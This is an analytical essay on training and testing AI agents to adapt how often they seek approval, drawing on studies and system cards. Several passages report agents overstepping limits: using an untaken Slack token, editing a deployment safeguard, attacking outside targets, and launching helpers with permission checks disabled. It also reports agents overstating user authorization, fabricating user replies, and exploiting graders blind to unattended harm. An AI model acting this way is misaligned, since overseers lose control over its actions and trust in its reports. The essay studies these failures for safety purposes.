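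The original tasks come with precise instructions, so an agent has little reason to ask questions. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite them as vague requests, which cut the average coding task from 194 words to 11. A simulated user, GPT-5-Nano, could use the original task to answer the agent's questions. The vague wording made questions valuable, because an agent trained to find functions had an F1 score of 44.1 with a vague request and nobody to ask, compared with 64.5 with precise instructions. (F1 combines the share of the agent's chosen functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that it found.) An untrained model did no better when it could ask questions, because it asked poor ones.

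Each user has one of 20 stated preferences. Training used 12 of them, and the researchers held out the other eight. Several of the training preferences resemble approval settings:

| What the user wants | Penalty for ignoring it |
| :--- | :--- |
| No questions at all | 1 if the agent asks anything |
| Questions only at the beginning | 1 if the agent asks later |
| At least three questions | 1 for each missing question |
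| Questions only after the agent has tried and become stuck | 0.1 for each question without a real obstacle |
| Multiple-choice questions only | 0.5 for each question in another form |

The total reward for an attempt is the sum of three parts:

*R* = *R*(task) + *R*(effort) + *R*(preference)

The task reward measures whether the agent solved the problem. The effort reward depends on how hard the agent's questions are for the user to answer. The agent gains 0.05 if the user can answer every question from the original instructions. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work from the user, such as inspecting the code. The preference reward adds 0.05 for full compliance and subtracts the penalties in the table.

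Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO. They then repeated the training without some of the rewards. In the table below, the effort score is the percentage of sessions that took little effort from the user. The preference score is the percentage of sessions in which the agent followed the user's preference, counting only sessions in which it asked something.

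| Rewards used in training | Coding: task | Coding: effort | Coding: preference | Research: task | Research: effort | Research: preference |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |
| Task and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
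| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |

Rewarding only task success made the model much better at the task but lowered its score for following preferences by about 12 points in coding and 17 in research. The model could read each preference, but following it earned no reward, so the model became less likely to do so, as the theory of the averaged policy predicts. Adding the other two rewards reversed the decline and barely changed the task score.

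In coding, the model trained on task and effort followed preferences even less often than the one trained on task alone. Training it to ask easy questions in general may have led it to neglect what individual users wanted. Similarly, if a developer penalizes unnecessary approval requests but doesn't reward required ones, the agent might skip both.

### When the trained agent asked

After training with all three rewards, the agent asked at least one question on 100% of vague coding requests, up from 50%, and on 85% of vague research requests, up from 51%. It still rarely asked when the instructions were precise, so it had learned to recognize when it lacked information. With the effort reward, the number of unanswerable questions rose early in training and then fell, which suggests that the agent first learned to ask more questions and then to ask better ones. Without that reward, the number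 kept rising.

In a smaller experiment, changing the reward changed how many questions the agent asked and how many of them were good. With neither bonuses nor penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and about half were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81, of which 90% were good. Adding the bonuses raised the number slightly, to 1.10, and the share of good questions to 93%.

These results don't show whether the agent obeyed users who wanted no questions. The preference score leaves out sessions in which the agent asked nothing, so for these users it can record only disobedience. If the test on vague coding requests included them, the 100% rate would mean that the agent questioned them too, but Sun and colleagues don't give separate ask rates for each preference. The agent did have an incentive to comply, because the penalty was large enough to cancel the entire reward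 for a solved task.

The reward formula has another weakness that would matter for approvals. The algorithm limits each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts. An attempt that fails the task completely and ignores the user's preference scores 0, while one that fails but does everything else right scores at most 0.1. If training on approvals used the same limit, an agent that was going to fail its cleanup anyway would lose almost no reward by deleting a table without permission. A developer could avoid this by allowing negative totals.

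### Preferences the agent had not seen

All eight held-out preferences concern the form of a question. One user speaks only Italian, another wants five languages at once, and others want capital letters, no commas, a joke, exactly three sentences, several lines of quoted code, or a question wrapped in JSON (a format for structured data). The trained agent got better at following these preferences. Without the preference reward, the average improved at first and then declined after about 100 training steps. Compliance with the JSON format fell from nearly 100% to about 30%.

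This is encouraging evidence that training on some preferences helps an agent follow others. But it is weak evidence that an agent would generalize to an unfamiliar rule about when to ask, because the training set included all the preferences about timing and number. Instructions about form are also easier to generalize to, since an agent that can write Italian only has to notice the request, while an agent given a new approval rule has to decide which of its actions the rule covers. A better test would hold out "ask only at the beginning" and train on the rest.

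The learned behavior also carried over to other simulated users and to a harder task. When GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and other models played the user, the preference score ranged from 83% to 96%. When the agent had to repair code as well as find the faulty functions, training raised its success rate on vague requests from 29% to about 36% but slightly lowered its success rate on precise ones, from 56% to 53%.

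### What real people thought of the agent

Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience to repair code with one of three anonymous agents: the trained model, the original model or GPT-5. Each agent had 100 tasks. Average satisfaction was 3.75 for the trained model, 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained model solved 71% of its tasks, the original 70% and GPT-5 85%, so better interaction probably explains most of the difference in satisfaction between the trained model and the original.

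The trained model asked at least one question in 98% of sessions. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions, and more often complained that the other two agents asked too few. Some still found the trained model's questions excessive, repetitive or too general. It asked more easy questions than the other agents, but also more that took effort to answer, even though training had penalized those. The simulated user evidently estimated effort differently from real people.

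Participants also reported that the model sometimes kept asking for details they couldn't supply, even though the simulated users had sometimes replied that they didn't know during training. Of the participants' complaints, this one matters most when the owner is absent, because an agent that repeats a question to someone who has no answer might do the same when nobody is there.

### Permission and absence in UserVille

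The users in UserVille differ in what they want to be asked, but the agent's permissions never change. The harness in the function-finding task is read-only, so the agent could not delete or damage anything during training. The agent asked users for missing facts, and they never had to approve or refuse an action. An agent could do very well in this environment without learning that some actions need consent even when no information is missing.

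The users are also never absent. The user who accepts questions only at the beginning comes closest, but the agent is told about this restriction from the start and penalized directly for ignoring it. A real owner may leave without warning, as the users in Proactivity-Gym do, but nobody has trained an agent in that environment.

UserVille's users also state their preferences correctly, so the agent gets no practice with stale or false instructions. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a single model can learn to follow different stated preferences about questions if the reward depends on them.

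### Preferences the agent has to infer

*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied users who don't state their preferences. The agent talks with a simulated user for up to eight rounds. One simulated user is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to listen, and she withdraws if the agent gives advice. The training set has 128 simulated users with 32 hidden preferences, and the test set has another 100 users.

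Claude Sonnet 4 plays the user and scores the conversation from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues count a score above 0.7 as a success. When training started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, standard GRPO succeeded with 55% of the test characters and their method with 64%. A third method, which scales rewards across all users together, reached 39%.

Their method changes how GRPO scales its scores. It still subtracts the average reward for attempts with the same character, but it divides by a standard deviation calculated over all characters who share a preference:

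*A* = (*r* − μ*_q*) / σ*_k*

Here *r* is the reward for one attempt, μ*_q* is the average for character *q*, and σ*_k* is the standard deviation for everyone with preference *k*. Wang and colleagues introduced the pooled standard deviation to reduce noise, but it would also correct the bias in the earlier database example, where deleting averaged +0.8 and asking −0.8. If σ*_k* is calculated across both the tables the owner wants deleted and those the owner wants kept, it is about 0.62, and the averages become −0.24 for deleting and +0.24 for asking, so training correctly favors asking.

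The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent can infer a hidden setting. The agent sees a description of each character's personality and way of speaking, among other things, so it may guess part of the preference before the conversation starts. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the test characters have preferences absent from training, and they don't report the model's success rate before training. One AI model played both the user and the judge, and its judgments weren't checked against human ratings. The agent can also learn about a character from every reply, but it would get no replies from an absent owner.

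### Rewarding useful questions

The clarification experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier for its bonus on asking at the right time, also tested a reward for asking something useful. The method, called CIGAsk, measures how much the user's reply helps a model predict the correct answer *y*:

gain = log *P*(*y* | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(*y* | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model computes both probabilities. A question like "Which year do you mean?" produces a large gain if the table lists two years, while "Could you provide more context?" produces almost none. Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn and measured how often the model asked about ambiguous and clear requests. The last column shows how closely the model's final answers matched the correct ones in conversations where it asked a question.

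| Rewards in addition to answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score after asking |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Usefulness and timing | 87% | 26% | 0.768 |
| Timing only | 76% | 17% | 0.700 |
| Usefulness only | 17% | 4% | 0.733 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.657 |

The timing bonus accounted for most of the difference between ambiguous and clear requests, and the usefulness reward mainly improved the answers that followed.

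When the model under training, rather than the frozen copy, judged its questions, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its answers after asking were much worse. Without the timing bonus, the model more often failed to ask a proper question. Sometimes it wrote a question and then made up a plausible reply instead of waiting for the user. An agent that did this with an approval request would be giving itself permission, so the harness has to keep the owner's replies separate from anything the agent writes.

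Rewarding an agent for asking useful questions suits cases where it lacks information better than cases where it needs consent. If the frozen copy is already 99% sure of the right action, the largest gain from a reply is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, which Li and colleagues multiply by 0.3. The agent would then receive at most about 0.003 for asking, although the owner's rule may require approval however confident the agent is. These experiments also used a cooperative simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who always knew the answer, and each result comes from a single training run.

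### A simulated user who changes the agent's work

OpenAI has used a simulated user to train a released coding agent. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's changes. For example, if a person edited a file while the agent was working on it, the agent might restore the old version and lose the edit.

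When OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, a second model played a user who made conflicting edits mid-task, and GPT-5.3-Codex was rewarded for leaving those edits in place. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex harness for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

GPT-5-Codex scored 66% on OpenAI's test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 76%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 88%. thezvi points out in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that GPT-5.3-Codex still failed in 12% of cases. Its 12-point improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex can't be credited entirely to the simulated user, since successive models differ in many other ways.

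This training gave the agent practice with a person who both acts and answers questions during an episode, whereas most simulated users only answer questions. But the correct behavior was the same every time, so an agent could earn the reward by never undoing anyone's edits, without checking what the current user allows. It also didn't need to raise conflicts with the user, because silently working around an edit preserved it just as well. OpenAI relied on the added instructions to get the agent to ask.

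## How can adaptation be measured, and do current agents show it?

A test of adaptation has to change only the approval setting and count how often the agent asks for approval. None of the experiments described so far did this. The tester keeps the task, database and tools the same and runs the agent many times under each setting. The only things that change are the prompt lines that describe the setting, the permissions in the harness and the simulated owner's behavior. If the agent asks more often under one setting than another, by more than chance would explain, the setting caused the difference.

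The tester also needs versions of the task at several levels of risk. In the database example, the tester can set *p*, the risk that the owner wants to keep the table, by changing the evidence the agent finds. An empty table called `tmp_import` is probably safe to delete, while a table that the finance team queried last December probably isn't.

### A switching test

The switching effect is the change in how often the agent asks. If *A*(*s*, *p*) is the share of runs in which it asks in setting *s* at risk *p*, the effect of moving from setting *s*₂ to setting *s*₁ is

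*A*(*s*₁, *p*) − *A*(*s*₂, *p*)

The specialist gap is the reward an agent loses in one setting because it was trained for all of them. For each setting, the tester trains a specialist from the same starting model in that setting alone, then compares average rewards:

*R*(specialist, *s*, *p*) − *R*(agent, *s*, *p*)

The tester then measures the switching effect and the specialist gap again in held-out settings, and with new wordings of familiar settings.

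When the prompt states whether the owner is present, the payoffs from the earlier database example give exact predictions. An adaptive agent has no specialist gap in any row.

| *p* | Adaptive agent asks, owner present | Adaptive agent asks, nobody there | Averaged agent asks, either setting | Averaged agent's gap, owner present | Averaged agent's gap, nobody there |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
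| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The adaptive agent has a switching effect of 100 points at the three middle risk levels, and the averaged agent has none at any level. The two behave identically at the lowest and highest levels, so a test that uses only very safe and very dangerous tables can't distinguish them. The averaged agent's gap moves from one setting to the other as the risk changes, whereas an agent that is bad at cleaning databases would lose reward in every setting.

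An overall ask rate hides these differences. Suppose a test covers only *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.15, with the owner present in half of the runs. The adaptive agent asks in every run where the owner is present and in no others, while the averaged agent asks in every run at 0.15 and in none at 0.1. Both ask in 50% of runs, as does an agent that asks only when the owner is absent.

The switching effect alone can mislead a tester. At *p* = 0.3, an agent that asks a present owner but deletes the table when nobody is there also scores 100 points. The mistake shows up in its specialist gap, which is 0.85 in unattended runs because deleting earns −0.5 and leaving the table earns 0.35.

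The specialist needs checking too, because if its training never taught it to ask, both agents delete the table and the gap is zero. In a simulated database, the tester can calculate the best possible reward and compare the specialist's reward with it. With 21 settings, a randomized agent gets only about a twenty-first of its episodes in each one, so a small gap in every setting may just mean that it needs more training. Training 21 specialists would be expensive, but a few for sharply different settings would probably be enough.

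Testers can identify an agent that only matches words such as `on-request` by stating the same policy in a plain sentence. Switching the policy will then have far less effect on how often the agent asks for approval. As a control, the tester should also reword the prompt without changing its meaning. If rewording changes how often the agent asks as much as switching the policy does, the agent is reacting to the wording.

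Held-out settings should include some that call for more asking than usual and some that call for less, because an agent that becomes cautious whenever it meets an unfamiliar rule would pass a test that only tightened the rules. They should also change the rules for when the agent may ask, since the held-out preferences that Sun and colleagues tested concerned only the form of a question.

If the prompt doesn't reveal whether the owner is present, even a perfectly adaptive agent will at first ask equally often whether the owner is present or absent. To measure adaptation, the tester can put several suspicious tables in one database and compare how the agent acts after getting an answer with how it acts after getting no reply.

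Long runs diverge for reasons unrelated to the setting, and some never reach the suspicious table, so the tester can start runs just before the agent has to decide. Some runs should still start from the beginning, because in real use the agent may have read the approval policy an hour before it needs it. With 50 runs in each setting, the 95% margin of error on a switching effect can be as large as 20 percentage points, and with 200 it is at most about 10.

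### Confirmation policies that developers can write

With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, OpenAI changed how it trains models to ask users for confirmation during computer use (operating a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing). Its earlier training had taught the model a single rule for when to ask. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow written policies, with one platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and another that each developer can supply. In its release announcement, OpenAI says developers can write custom policies to suit different levels of risk tolerance. Using written policies also lets OpenAI correct a flawed one by editing its text.

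This is strong evidence that OpenAI has trained a model to adapt its confirmation requests. Because the model has to follow any developer's policy, it presumably saw more than one during training, although OpenAI doesn't say how many.

OpenAI also built a new version of its test for confirmations during computer use and ran it on GPT-5.4 and earlier models. It also tracks unnecessary confirmation requests on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI classes these requests as a form of deception, and its earlier research found them in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Measuring them is useful because an agent that always asks for confirmation could otherwise look safe. But OpenAI doesn't describe giving a model the same task under two different policies, so these tests don't show whether the model adapts when the policy changes.

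### GPT-6 Astra with and without a policy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer. OpenAI trained Astra, released in September 2026, to follow a confirmation policy in its instructions. The policy specifies when the model has to stop for the user's approval, for example before certain messages or purchases. OpenAI then ran Astra and three older models on difficult workplace tasks in email, web browsing, project management and sales, with and without the policy. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the percentage of misaligned outcomes, meaning unintended results such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data.

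| Outcome | Policy | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| All misaligned outcomes | No | 19.7 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| All misaligned outcomes | Yes | 7.2 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transactions | No | 33.5 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 6.8 |
| Unauthorized transactions | Yes | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorized external messages | No | 15.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 1.7 |
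| Unauthorized external messages | Yes | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Destructive actions | No | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Destructive actions | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy cut the overall rate by more than half in all three GPT-5.6 models, so a written policy does change what these models do. Astra's overall rate hardly changed, but it was already so low that the comparison can't show how strongly Astra responds to a policy. An agent that was careful under any rules would produce similar figures.

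OpenAI counted harm but didn't report how often the models asked for approval. A model could have avoided harm by asking, finding the safe route or leaving a step undone, so one that asked before every click would have scored very well. The comparison also didn't include a permissive policy, under which the right choice would have been to go ahead without asking.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cleaner comparison, which OpenAI summarizes in the same card. Astra worked on simulated hacking challenges in which an internet connection appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out malicious actions outside the challenge, such as attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled the internet out, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). This is a large switching effect for a prohibition,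 but it still doesn't show a switching effect for asking permission.

The institute also found that Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated. In the database example, an agent that behaved this way would recognize that it needed the owner's agreement and then delete the table anyway because nobody was there to refuse. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it could behave differently in real use.

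Astra behaved better after an explicit refusal than after a warning or access error. For a test it built after Astra's training had ended, OpenAI started runs just after a reviewing model had blocked an action. Astra never tried to get around the block, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar. When the obstacle was a warning or access error in the environment, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

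### Permissions that change during a task

OpenAI also uses Astra to power dots, agents that run continuously and take on new work without a prompt each time. Their permissions can change while they work, so OpenAI built a test in which something changes partway through each episode, such as the user revoking a permission or narrowing the task. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which a permission changed explicitly.

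This is the most direct evidence of adaptation in a current agent. But 17 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. OpenAI emphasizes pausing work that is no longer authorized, which an overcautious agent would also do. A fuller test would also grant new permissions and check that the agent stops asking for approval it no longer needs.

Dots did less well when they had to infer the change. In another test, they worked through a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without announcement, and they had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI flagged a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of seven-task series and 19.7% of twelve-task series. It found no severe violations. Most of the increase is probably because longer series have more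 chances for mistakes. If every task is equally likely to be flagged, the rate per task rises only from about 1.3% to 1.8%.

OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots because they work unsupervised for longer than Codex does. On tasks OpenAI chose for their difficulty, Astra's rate of severe misalignment was 0.84% in dots and slightly higher in Codex. The products differ in their harness, their policy and the priority they give the policy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any of these. In other tests, human testers found that dots sometimes disclosed sensitive information or failed to seek confirmation. OpenAI then revised the policy, which fixed the problem in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

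An agent can also change permission and approval settings itself. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model, and a monitor flagged 34 of them for behavior that a user would strongly object to. In one flagged task, the user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra enabled every available action for the helper and turned off approval for individual actions. A switching test should also record whether the agent changes its own permissions or those of agents it creates.

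### Claude Mythos and Fable

In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints but somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. It might therefore follow a rule against deleting tables until a message claimed that the owner had approved. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized, and launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which is reassuring about ordinary use but doesn't show how the model's behavior changes between settings.

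The next version came out on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists too much caution, such as asking for unneeded approvals or holding back routine work, among the problems developers may see in agents and can correct through the prompt and the notes an agent carries.

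Fable 5.2 also sometimes ends a long task early with an offer to continue. A user at the keyboard can accept right away, but in an overnight run the offer, like an unanswered question, stops the work until someone replies. Fable 5.2 ends tasks early more often when the developer selects a low or medium reasoning effort, so a switching test has to hold the effort level constant.

### Limits on the number of questions

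A tester can also vary how many questions the agent may ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave eight models a budget of one, two or three questions per task. The 382 test tasks involved online shopping and customer service in retail, airlines and telecom. A simulated customer opened with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Exchanges that the company's policy required, such as checking the customer's identity, didn't count toward the budget.

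Zhang and colleagues measured the burden on the user as well as the number of questions. Another model rated each question's readability *r* from 0 to 20 and its value *v* from 0 to 10, and the question's attention cost was

1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

A clear, useful question with *r* = 16 and *v* = 8 has a cost of 1.4, and the worst possible question has a cost of 3. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges found the one with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties.

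Without a budget, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. The table compares each budget with unlimited asking.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost (out of 100) | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The share of total reward overstates how well the budgets work, because the models earn much of that reward without asking anything. With a single question, they keep only about half of the extra reward they gain from asking.

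The models differed greatly in how well they asked. When they could ask freely, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained 7.3 to 7.8 points of reward per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points by asking 5.7 questions, while Astra gained 31.9 by asking 1.6. When Zhang and colleagues valued each unit of attention at three points of reward, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. The ideal ask rate therefore depends on the model as well as the setting, which is another reason to compare an agent with a specialist trained from the same starting point.

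Budgets helped less when the agents had to search documents to answer a research question. On this task, five models with budgets of one to eight questions reduced attention cost by only 16% and lost 3.1 points.

### Coping with a limit and respecting one

The prompt stated the question budget, but the harness also enforced it. Once an agent had used up its questions, the harness blocked any more and returned an instruction to proceed with reasonable defaults. If the agent kept asking, the harness eventually replaced its message with a statement that it couldn't make further progress. For three GPT models in the customer-service domains, the rate of this fallback was 6.2% with a budget of one question and 2.6% with a budget of three. The study therefore mainly measures how well agents cope with a limit. A tester could find out whether agents choose to respect a limit by stating the same budget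 without enforcing it.

In the closest result, the prompt only told the agent to ask sparingly. This reduced attention cost by 16%, much less than any enforced budget did. But the instruction included no number, so an agent that asked one fewer question could reasonably count as having followed it.

The counts of required exchanges are more encouraging. The models made 3.44 per task with no limit, 3.66 when instructed to ask sparingly, and 3.67 on average with budgets, even though optional questions fell by half. Pressure to ask less evidently didn't make the agents skip exchanges that policy required, at least on average. An approval policy needs to distinguish required from optional questions, because an agent told not to bother its owner must still ask before a deletion that requires consent.

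In other ways, the study is very different from asking for approval. Only 5% of the optional questions were confirmations, and 76% sought missing information. The customer was also always present. Refusing to answer and telling the agent to use its best judgment is reasonable when the question is about shoe sizes, but in the database example it would amount to permission to guess.

To choose better questions, Zhang and colleagues also had the model review each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. This reduced attention cost by a further 13% and removed most low-value questions. Without the record, the review made results slightly worse at equal cost. In telecom tasks with Astra, the agent repeated a question about the phone line in 36% of sessions when the review had no record, compared with 1% when it had one. A record of unanswered questions might similarly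 stop an agent from repeatedly asking an absent owner.

Under the same budgets, their version of the value-of-information method from Dong and colleagues chose less valuable questions than the models chose unaided, and it earned 4.6 fewer points at equal cost. The test covered only three GPT models, and their version measured the reduction in uncertainty instead of the expected gain in reward, so the result suggests caution about approximating the method but does not refute it.

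The effect of reviewing questions against the record also depended on the simulated customer. When the agent could ask only one question, reviewing raised Astra's reward by 11.7 points with customers who revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points with customers who followed the benchmark's original instructions. A switching test should therefore include both owners who volunteer information and owners who reveal only what they are asked for.

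### The training behind the behavior

OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 and Astra to follow written confirmation policies, but it doesn't say whether each episode used a newly drawn policy, whether the simulated users were ever absent or whether the reward penalized unnecessary questions. Other kinds of training could produce the same results. The models may have imitated examples of agents following different policies. They may also treat a confirmation policy like any other instruction, in which case general instruction-following training would be enough.

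The comparison between Sol and Astra doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI also changed many other things between the two models, including the mix of pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared finished models from several companies, and those models differ from each other even more.

Anyone with access to these models can measure their switching effects, but outsiders can't measure the specialist gap because that requires training new copies. To learn whether randomization causes adaptation, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, one with a fixed setting and one with varied settings, on the same tasks for the same number of episodes, and then give both the switching test.

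## Which behavior should change with the setting, and which should not?

How often an agent asks for approval should depend on whether anyone can answer, but it should always treat a wrong deletion as equally serious. Suppose an agent is working on a database whose owner has gone home. Asking is pointless, but finance's yearly report will still fail if the agent deletes the table behind it. The agent should therefore leave the table and flag it, or take a step that someone can undo later.

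### Asking less without taking more risk

In the database example, a wrong deletion loses 4 in every setting, but the agent's best choice still varies. When the owner is present, deleting without asking is best only if *p* is below 0.025, because asking reduces the payoff so little. When nobody is there, the main alternative is to leave the table alone, which earns 0.35, so deleting is best up to *p* = 0.13. An agent that follows these payoffs exactly therefore takes bigger risks in unattended runs, which some owners would not accept.

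This difference disappears if the agent can take a reversible step, such as renaming the table and recording the new name in its report. Renaming earns 0.95 if the owner wanted the table gone and −0.35 if not, since someone has to find the fault and change the name back. The average is 0.95 − 1.3*p*. Permanent deletion is then better than renaming only when *p* is below about 0.014, whether or not the owner is there. In an unattended run with *p* = 0.3, renaming earns an average of 0.56, compared with 0.35 for leaving the table alone. Leaving it alone is better when *p* is above about 0.46.

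To learn this, the agent needs tools for renaming, copying or archiving during training, and a grader that gives credit for using them. If renaming also requires approval, the agent should leave the table as it is.

### When the grader checks for harm only under supervision

A developer might penalize harmful deletions by having the simulated owner complain about them. In unattended episodes nobody complains, so the grader checks only whether the database table is gone, and deleting it always earns a reward of 1. The table shows which behavior earns the most reward in each case, leaving out renaming.

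| *p* | Owner present | Nobody there, harm penalized | Nobody there, harm ignored |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 0.02 | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| 0.1 | Ask | Delete | Delete |
| 0.3 | Ask | Leave | Delete |
| 0.6 | Leave | Leave | Delete |

If the grader ignores harm in unattended episodes, the agent learns to be careful only when the owner is present. At *p* = 0.6, the agent gets a reward of 1 for an unattended deletion whose true value averages −2. Adding more attended episodes would not correct this, because the agent can tell the two kinds of episode apart.

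Occasional checks may not be enough either. If the grader catches a share *d* of the wrong deletions in unattended episodes, deleting earns 1 − 5*dp* on average. The agent will prefer to leave the table alone only if the grader catches at least 43% of wrong deletions when *p* = 0.3, and at least 87% when *p* = 0.15.

Equal penalties remove the incentive. The simulator specifies which tables the owner wants in every episode, so the grader can subtract the same amount for a wrong deletion whether or not the simulated owner is present. The expected penalty has to match, so a grader that catches only half of the wrong deletions would have to penalize each one it catches by 9 instead of 4.

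### Limits that hold in every setting

Some actions should stay off limits however much freedom the agent has. OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. In one, the user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, the user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception.

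OpenAI attributes misaligned behavior in coding to overeagerness and to assuming that actions are allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited them. The main argument for fixed limits is that an approval policy can't list in advance every action it should prohibit. Under any setting, for example, an agent should not use credentials that nobody gave it, weaken safeguards, expand its own permissions or misreport what it did.

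Fixed limits should also be easier to train than approval behavior, because the right action is the same in every setting. A policy that averages across settings will still take that action, and updates from different settings don't conflict.

Some evidence suggests that such limits carry over to new situations. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of each answer in infrastructure outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted infrastructure in 55.4% of cases and Astra did so in none, although Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI had not built training environments to resemble this test, but its training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks.

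An agent may recognize a limit and still not respect it. In its simulated hacking challenges, the UK AI Security Institute examined a subset of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds. Astra considered the scope of its task in all of them, but often attacked outside targets anyway.

Too many fixed limits would make configurable autonomy useless. If agents could never delete anything without approval, an owner would gain nothing by telling them that a database is a throwaway copy. At *p* = 0.02, leaving a table in place instead of deleting it loses 0.55, and a large cleanup may involve hundreds of tables. Agents in Proactivity-Gym already failed to make a valid attempt at most of the actions users had delegated to them, and more prohibitions could make that worse.

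One way to choose the limits is to ask who bears the loss. Owners can accept risks to their own database tables, so they should be able to decide whether deletions need approval. They can't accept risks on behalf of a stranger whose server the agent might break into. Accurate reporting should be required under every setting for a different reason. Owners need to know what the agent has been doing before they can sensibly give it more freedom.

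Some limits could be adjustable only to make them stricter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Approval settings could work similarly, with the same minimum restrictions under every setting and additional ones under some. Training would then need episodes that combine the most permissive setting with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Otherwise the agent might learn that full access lifts every restriction.

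### False grants of permission

An agent that adapts to its setting also has to ignore false approvals. The user can change the setting through the harness, but a web page, file, tool output or message from another agent can't.

To teach this, the training system can draw a setting *s*, put a false claim that the setting is looser into the task material the agent reads, and grade the agent by *s*. Other episodes should include real setting changes made through the harness, or the agent may learn to ignore all changes. When the agent doubts a claim, it can ask the owner, if present, or otherwise leave the table alone and report the claim.

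The grader should penalize acting on an unauthorized claim even when the table turns out to be unwanted. Suppose it looks only at outcomes, and a share *r* of such claims in training are true. Deleting the table on the strength of a claim then earns

*r* − 4(1 − *r*) = 5*r* − 4

on average, which is better than leaving it for 0.35 whenever *r* is above 0.87. The agent would learn to trust any source that was usually reliable in training, and an attacker could take advantage of that.

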